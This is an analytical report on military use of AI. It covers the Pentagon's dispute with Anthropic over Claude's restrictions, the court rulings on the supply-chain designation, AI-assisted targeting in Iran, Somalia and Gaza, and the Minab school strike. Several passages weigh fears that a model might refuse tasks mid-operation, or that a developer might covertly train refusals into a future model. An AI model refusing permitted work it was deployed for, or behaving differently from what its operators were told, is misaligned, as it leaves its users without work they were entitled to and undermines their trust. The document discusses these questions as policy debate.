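The Pentagon's main argument is that elected politicians should decide how the military uses AI, because they make the law and can lose office over their military decisions, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth told him that no supplier would hold a "veto power" over the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) made a narrower version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies essential AI while keeping control over lawful military uses.

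Recalling the Maduro raid on a podcast, Michael also asked, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next raid and left troops at risk. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander defending a base against a swarm of drones would not have time to make that call.

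Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the weapons uses in question. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law had not anticipated AI. If an agency lawfully held a million separate records about Americans, no office could read them all together, but a language model could turn them into a profile of each person, and every step might be legal. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

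Both sides could be right about their main point, because a model can be too unreliable for a task while the decision to use it still belongs to the government. Michael's fear of a refusal in the middle of an operation is a separate issue. No software enforced Anthropic's contract, so the contract could not stop Claude from answering. Training can make a model refuse, but a new contract does not change the training of a model that is already installed. The "all lawful purposes" wording would therefore have settled who decides without making a refusal less likely. Testing the model or keeping a second one ready would address that risk more directly.

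The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". That came close to conceding that the company could not have avoided the designation by signing, which is what she concluded. The Pentagon's best reply is that training reflects the views of the people who do it, so a company that objects to a use may teach its next model to refuse it, and tests may not reveal every refusal.

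Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Earlier versions of the policy may have forbidden these uses, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that only the two restrictions were still in dispute by the end of the talks.

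### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems against sabotage through foreign suppliers. The other is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California. Challenges to the second go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

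| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No (majority); yes (dissent) |
| Ruling | Northern District of California, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September, by two to one: lawful |
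| Status in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She found no evidence that the company could disable or alter Claude once the military had installed it, and the government no longer relied on the claim that it could. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the official record did not show which of those measures Hegseth had considered. She also held that the government had to give Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, and that neither law nor evidence supported the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

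In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It held that section 4713 is broader, relying on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that these words must also mean something hostile because they end a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority read them neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control", according to the quotation in Anthropic's petition for a rehearing (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse some requests manipulates it, whatever the developer's reasons.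 Henderson agreed with Anthropic that the law requires malice.

The judges also used some of the same facts differently. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the disease-control incident, as evidence that it might fail in an operation. Judge Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had solved the problem. The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the ban, that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation his executive had asked about. These may be two different episodes. The D.C. Circuit also required less of the government. It asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national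 security was at stake.

The difference in wording between the two laws cannot explain why the courts disagreed on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the criticism and the designation, and said that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both sides can cite Michael's four-page memo, in which he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth's announcement, with its complaints about "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling", fits Lin's reading better. But the government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic and Amodei had long argued for AI safety, and that the penalty came only after the company refused to drop its restrictions.

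The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the majority's reading and questions whether a logistics company that will not send its employees into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk too. That example is very different from a model that the military has built into its targeting software. Still, besides ending a contract, a designation can stop other companies from using the supplier's product in their own military work. But under section 4713, a contractor may keep Claude for unrelated business and has to remove it from military contracts only when a contracting officer orders this in writing, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely.

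Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, although the dissent and the contrary ruling in California also help Anthropic.

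### Moving to other models

Trump's ban came just before the war with Iran, and the Pentagon could not carry it out quickly. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters in March that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude (Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026)). On 17 March Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By that estimate, the 38-day air campaign ended before the move began. The government was therefore relying on Claude in combat while arguing in court that it could not trust Anthropic.

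To replace a model, technicians have to remove it from each program separately, and the new model has to pass its own security reviews. Scientific American points out that staff also have to learn the new model's weaknesses, because each model fails in its own way. If an analyst has spent several months learning which of Claude's summaries to double-check, much of that knowledge won't apply to a different model's summaries.

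In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). The original order of 5 March set a 180-day deadline, which ended on 1 September, but the Pentagon later worked towards 30 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In November he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything else that Anthropic refuses to do. His statement does not confirm that the last 10 percent has moved or rule out other uses of Claude. Officials have treated Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software, as a separate matter, and news reports in April said that the National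 Security Agency had begun to use it.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision and gave no measurements. Speed is the easiest quality for users to notice, but measuring how often each model gets a unit's location wrong takes a systematic test.

He made a stronger point when he said that relying on a single model was a mistake for the Pentagon "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". Any supplier can go bankrupt, fall behind its competitors or have a product fail. With several approved models, the Pentagon can compare them and switch if one refuses a task. But this only helps if staff have already tested the second model on the same work, and it doesn't reduce dependence elsewhere in the supply chain. For example, all the models in Maven still run inside Palantir's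 platform.

### What a supplier can see and enforce

The public version of Claude comes with software that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block an answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores, read the military's prompts, or change or shut down the installed model. Its two restrictions on military use were promises in a contract, and it had no direct way to tell whether anyone had broken them.

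A supplier in this position can learn about misuse only from a partner, a journalist or someone inside the military, or by asking. The Anthropic executive asked after the Maduro raid, but Michael later cited an executive's question about an operation as one of the reasons for the designation, which other suppliers have presumably noticed. A supplier that learned of a violation would still have to argue its case before officials or judges, and some of the evidence would probably be classified.

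A supplier can have more control over an unapproved installation than over an approved one. In October WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude account to a Pentagon system on the unclassified NIPRNet, where it ran for about two months and apparently sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. If the report is right, the account would normally have had the commercial safeguards that Claude Gov lacks, and Anthropic could have closed it.

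A supplier to a classified network has the most influence before delivery, when it decides how to train the model and which terms to accept. It regains some influence when the military wants a newer version, because it can refuse to provide one. The installed model would keep working but would gradually fall behind those competitors deliver to the same network.

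## What US use in staff work and combat has shown

Most public results from the US military's use of AI measure output, such as hours saved or targets struck. It is much harder to find out whether the work was correct, how many civilians died and whether a war achieved its aims. Higher output doesn't guarantee better outcomes. For example, a headquarters that approves targets twice as fast with the same error rate makes twice as many errors in a day.

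### Hours saved in staff work

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, reported two time savings in staff work at a conference on 6 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said his team and cyber officers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division built an agent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, that cut one of the officers' workflows from 100 hours to 15. He said a second tool, which drafts short reports on events as they happen, cut that task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Its users were FBI, Coast Guard and military staff on the White House's World Cup task force, not a combat unit.

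Both figures come from the team that built the tools. In the published remarks, Hetrick doesn't explain what the cyber task was, how the 100 hours were measured, or whether the 15 hours include checking the agent's work. If officers needed another 25 hours for checks, the saving would fall from 85 hours to 60. Other units may also save less, because few have the developers in the same tent.

The Army also has a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. It answers from a collection of approved Army procedures. An Army IT specialist said it reduces senior recruiters' workload, but gave no figures. The Army could measure its accuracy fairly easily by asking it several hundred old questions and comparing the answers with the rules.

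### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to figures The Washington Institute cites, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Sources disagree about what the figure of 13,000 targets covers. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) attributes it to US and Israeli forces together in the first month. *The AI War on Iran*, from Democracy Now!, reports that the Trump administration's count for US forces alone was 11,000 on 31 March, the 32nd day. Six more days at the same average rate, about 340 a day, would bring that count to about 13,000, so the figure fits US forces alone over 38 days better.

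Commanders and suppliers credit AI with much of this speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the same month that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan strikes on about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. By his figures, planning each target took 1,300 to 2,600 times as much labour in 2003. If that one person worked 12 hours a day, they spent about five minutes on each target, which is enough to review an existing file but not to investigate afresh what a building is used for.

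Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 200 kilometres in 20 minutes and half a kilometre in three seconds, so a faster warning could save a crew. To measure the benefit, outsiders would need to know how many warnings were correct and how many led a pilot to change course.

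### How much of the strike rate AI explains

Nobody can calculate from public evidence what share of the 13,000 strikes depended on AI. The military did not run a comparable campaign without AI, and many of the targets were in its databases long before the war. Even if US forces struck all of the "hundreds" of targets that Maven with Claude reportedly generated beforehand, some of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day must have come from other sources.

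The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how large an attack the president orders. Boot reports that US forces fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, argues that the military could use AI this way only because it had spent decades building networks and training staff.

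An earlier operation supports this view. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them, according to Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes. The Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites. Maven has improved since then, but the first day in Iran was more than ten times larger mainly because Washington had ordered a war rather than a reprisal.

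Preparing targets faster raises the strike rate only if slow preparation was limiting it. Suppose staff can prepare 200 targets a day by hand and 2,000 with AI, but aircraft and missiles can reach only 340. AI then adds 1,800 prepared targets a day but only 140 strikes. The Pentagon can estimate the real numbers from its records, because its planners know how many approved targets were waiting for an aircraft on any given day.

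### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. The Trump administration first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

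The most detailed account of the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, the main targeting database listed the school's site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. The listing had once been correct, because the school stood less than 100 yards from an IRGC naval base and had been inside its perimeter. By about 2017, however, walls and separate entrances divided the two. Commercial satellite images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field.

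In 2019 an intelligence analyst noted some of these changes in a separate system, but the main targeting database still had the old label. The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which showed signs of a school eight years before the strike. The staff's images may have been older than reported or less detailed than the commercial ones, or someone may have missed the signs of a school in them.

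The officials blamed several preventable lapses. Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence.

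The public evidence about AI's role is mixed. There is good evidence that staff used Maven to prepare the opening strikes. According to people familiar with the inquiry, Maven cut the work on target lists, including checks on whether each target suited the operation's aims, from hours to minutes. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry, so outsiders cannot verify it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of the reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. It is also not publicly known whether a language model summarised the site's file or whether software moved the site up a ranked list.

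Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That is compatible with the officials' account, because Maven may have met the contract's requirements while its users assumed that it also checked for old intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies. It might still have missed the error at Minab unless it could read the separate system that held the analyst's note.

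The false label did not come from AI, and a planner working on paper would have seen it too. People have made terrible targeting errors without AI, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. But a slower process gives someone more chances to ask for a recent photograph. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

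The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings and Maven's records for the site, which might show who opened the file, for how long and with which images. Investigators had begun interviewing service members by the summer. But CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

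A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its nonbinding report covers Minab and a strike in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people at a sports complex and in nearby homes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

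### Somalia before and after Maven

One terrible strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a study published by The Intercept and Airwars in November. He compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition reached the base of US special forces there. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives these numbers; the deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from them.

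| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to the 35 deaths associated with more strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets.

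The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but the rise may be due to chance. If the strikes were independent and the risk had not changed, a difference this large would still appear roughly one time in four.

Policy changed at almost the same time as the technology. Earlier in 2017, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military also used more contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and deaths without AI. Some of the strikes in the "before" period also took place under the looser rules, which further weakens the comparison.

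The study also does not establish which strikes involved Maven, because that information is classified. Special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected the early software, so some strikes in the "after" period may have had no help from AI. Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US strikes since 2007 killed between 91 and 167 civilians, counting only deaths that US forces confirmed or that Airwars found fairly well reported. The study's minimums total 104 in just four years, so it seems to include weaker reports. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) says the think tank New America counted only 6 to 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term. The military's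 figures are lower still, but they are a poor check. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the military admitted to two civilian casualties in more than a decade, although its internal documents listed reports of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

The study concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That is much easier to defend than its headline's suggestion that AI caused more deaths, which the study doesn't show. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but gave no data. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but only the Pentagon has the records to do it.

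### Whether speed was mistaken for success

Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in Iran in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten American interests. But by late November, according to O'Connor, Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the few tankers risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had died in the first day's attacks, and his son had replaced him. Cooper's claim could still be correct, because he doesn't specify how much Iran's ability had to be degraded, and any heavy bombing campaign would probably degrade it to some extent.

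Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the targeting systems produce as many valuable military targets as possible but do not show whether striking more of them will win the war. He also warned that staff have very little time to review each target, and that because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects.

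In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". This supports Feldstein's point about strategy, because the United States had struck most of its planned targets without ending the war, and finding more targets faster would not have solved that problem.

His claim about what leaders believed is harder to establish. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, and Cooper said in March that AI helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Both valued speed, but neither statement shows that they expected it to win the war. *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*, an article for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, suggested that detailed AI-generated target files may have made the war look quick and low-risk to decision makers. The planning papers and the advice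 that Trump received would show whether the files had that effect.

Other critics think AI mattered less than Feldstein implies. O'Brien, in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now*, argues that AI was not decisive and that the United States lost after using up munitions that would take years to replace. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees another failure of strategic air power, this one aided by AI. The CNA commentary accepts that AI made targeting faster and more accurate, although it gives no error rates. It blames physical obstacles, namely that Iran had too many scattered drones and had mobile launchers that could survive constant surveillance. If these critics are right, better software would have changed little. It might even have worsened the munitions shortage, if staffs had prepared more targets and commanders had fired at them.

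The political scientist Matthew Kroenig defended the US campaign against Iran in *Foreign Policy*, arguing that the United States won "on points" by seriously damaging Iran's nuclear programme, armed forces, arms industry and leadership. Drezner (2026), in *Did the U.S. Actually Win the Iran War?*, replies that Trump's stated goals included regime change and the destruction of Iran's missile industry, neither of which happened, and that nothing in the campaign damaged the nuclear programme. He concedes that it partly cut Iran off from its allied militias. They disagree mostly about which goals count, a question that measuring Maven's performance cannot settle.

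A narrower defence is that the software was never meant to choose a war's aims. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. On this view, Conley's faster warnings were valuable whether or not the war was wise. This defence of the tools is fair, but it doesn't address the criticism of leaders who cite the number of targets struck as evidence of success.

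## How Israel, Ukraine and NATO members use such systems

Israel built software to propose targets in Gaza and bought language tools from American companies to process the intelligence behind those targets. NATO bought a version of Maven for its headquarters. In 2022, Ukraine received target locations from a US Army corps that used Maven. The United Arab Emirates now shares a small AI team with the US military. These arrangements differ in who can see the underlying data and so could notice a mistake.

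### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people. Published descriptions of both fit older kinds of machine learning rather than language models.

Gospel processes surveillance data to produce a list of structures. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), which draws on press interviews with intelligence analysts, the list includes tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock people into pressuring Hamas. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and that the army said Gospel had helped select many of them while reducing civilian casualties. Israel's rate was about 320 targets a day, close to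 the later US rate in Iran, although the two militaries may count targets differently.

The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation based on testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of such characteristics, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Civilians also change phones and move often when bombing drives them from their homes.

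Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender probably uses a method called positive-unlabeled learning. Developers give the software one group of people they have labelled as militants and a much larger group without labels, which contains mostly civilians but also some unidentified militants. The software finds characteristics that are more common in the first group and uses them to score everyone else. Officers then choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

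A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose 2,000 of a town's 100,000 residents are militants. At a high threshold, the software marks 1,800 of them and 0.2 percent of the civilians, or 196 people, so about 10 percent of those marked are civilians. At a lower threshold, it marks 1,900 militants and 1 percent of the civilians, or 980 people. Lowering the threshold adds 100 militants and 784 civilians, and raises the share of civilians among those marked to 34 percent.

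### The reported error rate and approval times

Lavender's best-known error rate is 10 percent. The officers told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

One senior officer said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If the 10 percent error rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 had no affiliation with Hamas. But the same officer said that the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and that the software then began to mark police and civil defence workers. The error rate probably rose on those days, and the original sample could not have measured the increase. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so 37,000 is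 not a count of attacks.

The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, a looser standard than the legal test for who may be attacked. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. An analyst could correctly judge such an employee to be "affiliated with Hamas" even though an attack on him might be unlawful.

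The same senior officer gave the figure of 20 seconds for each approval, and he was describing targets that Lavender had marked as junior militants. He said he used the time to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He also said the strike still needed a separate assessment of harm to civilians. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or ambulance driver. His account doesn't establish how long other officers took, or how long anyone spent on senior commanders.

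A strike on a person at home can also go wrong because of errors made after Lavender has marked him. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" uses phone location to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. The alert is reliable only if the phone belongs to that person and he is carrying it. If Lavender's label, the phone's owner and the location were each right 90 percent of the time, independently, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but did not confirm the technical details. It considers phone location too inaccurate to justify a strike by itself.

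The army, not software, decided how many civilians it was willing to kill. Two of the officers said it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this account. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it weighs expected civilian harm for each strike individually, which contradicts the claim of a fixed allowance.

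*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a legal analysis, notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers, which narrows the dispute. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect a gap between rules and practice, since an army can require an independent examination that officers under pressure cut to a few seconds.

The army's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results, set a threshold and used the tool to find Hamas missile commanders in May 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. The army could reply that it used a different system after October 2023, but it would have to say which one.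 The lecture is good evidence that such a tool exists, but it does not support the claim about 20-second approvals. The officer stressed that people made the final decisions.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found population figures and troop positions for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data resembled those behind a map that officers had shown to journalists, which was based on tracking more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each area. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Many residents could not charge their phones after Israel cut off electricity, so an occupied block could appear empty in the phone data.

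The army could test the officers' claims against its own records. Computer logs may show when an analyst opened each file and when someone approved the strike. The army could also use a new sample to measure the error rate at every threshold it used.

### Commercial cloud services and language models

American companies supplied other parts of Israel's intelligence work. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* cites records from Israel's Defense Ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary showing that the ministry bought AI services through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In the war's first year, translation accounted for about half of the average monthly use of these services, and OpenAI's GPT-4, then a frontier model, accounted for about a quarter. About a third of the purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, but the records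 do not show whether GPT-4 ran on them.

The army's use grew very quickly, but two investigations give different figures. The leaked records put its use of Azure's AI services in March 2024 at 64 times the level of the month before the war. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, put its use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology that month at nearly 200 times the pre-war level. The two investigations used different documents and may have counted different services or started from different dates. Both multiples are large partly because the army had made little use of these services before the war.

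Besides software, the ministry bought engineering support. Between October 2023 and June 2024 it paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours, roughly what 13 full-time engineers would work in that period.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the army uses Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Officers then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the army's own targeting systems to work out a location. A translation error early in this process can therefore affect a target that a different program proposes. The army says an Arabic speaker should check translations, but one intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations into Hebrew. This is more direct evidence that a language tool contributed to a targeting error than any made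 public about Claude in Iran, but it comes from one anonymous officer, who did not say which tool was at fault.

Microsoft later acknowledged supplying the Israeli military with software, professional services and cloud storage. It said it had reviewed the matter and hired an outside firm to investigate further, but it did not name the firm or publish its report, according to Fortune.

OpenAI's terms forbade "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, but the ban had little visible effect on the Israeli military. OpenAI refused Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model, yet the army had been buying GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure since August 2023. OpenAI says it has no partnership with the Israeli military, which may be true because Microsoft was the seller.

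Unit 8200 also began to train its own language model. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects in intercepted calls. The unit therefore collected about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from its surveillance of Palestinians. Everyday calls with no intelligence value were useful because the model could learn from them how people speak. The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the magazine could not establish whether the army had begun using it.

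Israel was already using smaller language models in the West Bank to help select people for arrest rather than for airstrikes. Sources said the models searched conversations for anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers, and that commanders who didn't know Arabic could read the translations. The sources worried less about accuracy than about the number of arrests the models made possible. Israel can detain Palestinians for renewable six-month terms without charge, so even an accurate summary of an angry phone call could contribute to someone's detention.

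### NATO's version of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of a finished platform, Maven Smart System NATO, on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining what it needed, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's technology agency, NCIA. The platform is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. It includes language models and other machine learning, and is designed for targeting, planning, combining intelligence and helping commanders make decisions.

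NATO bought Palantir's Maven platform without a competition. It did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that a representative of the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium defended the choice by saying Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. The nine may include the United States, and "active" could mean anything from a few licences to use across a whole national headquarters.

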